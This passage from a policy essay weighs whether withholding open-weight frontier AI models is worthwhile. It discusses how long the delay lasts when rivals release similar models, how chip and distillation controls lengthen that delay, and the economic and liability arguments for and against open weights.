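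The same reasoning supports fewer restrictions on weaker models. Toh and Jain, who want to withhold the most capable models, list many benefits of open weights, including private use, research and less dependence on a few suppliers. They also cite a 2024 US government study that found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time but advised the government to keep monitoring. Models have become much more capable since then, so that finding is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

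### What happens if someone else publishes

The table on delay leaves out other developers. If a rival publishes an equally capable model next week, the public gets the benefits and the harm anyway, and the cautious developer's delay changes only whose model people use. Another article in Just Security applies this argument to American policy. It argues that most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build frontier models, so they will build on Chinese open weights if they can't get American ones. The House committees accept part of this argument and recommend a national effort to produce American open-weight models.

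In 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. According to the House committees, an American developer reported five months later that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks at a similar level. If that comparison is right, withholding Mythos Preview delayed public access to these abilities by roughly five months. That gives defenders some time to fix flaws, but much less than one might expect from a permanent restriction.

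The delay gained by withholding weights can change. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter control of chips and distillation could widen the gap between Chinese and Western models to about nine months, up from three to six in September. Restrictions on chips and distillation can therefore make withholding weights more useful.

Another objection to open weights is economic. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in new frontier models. Letting people use a nonrival good freely has long conflicted with funding the next one. International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. So far, spending on the largest models has kept rising while free ones improved, so any discouragement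 hasn't been strong enough to stop that growth. People who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome some reduction in investment.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should have the same duty to reduce foreseeable risks as everyone else. The developer of a hosted model can meet that duty by adding filters as problems appear, but the developer of an open model has to reduce the risks before release. If it can't make a very capable model safe without filters, the duty could have the same effect as a ban on publishing that model.
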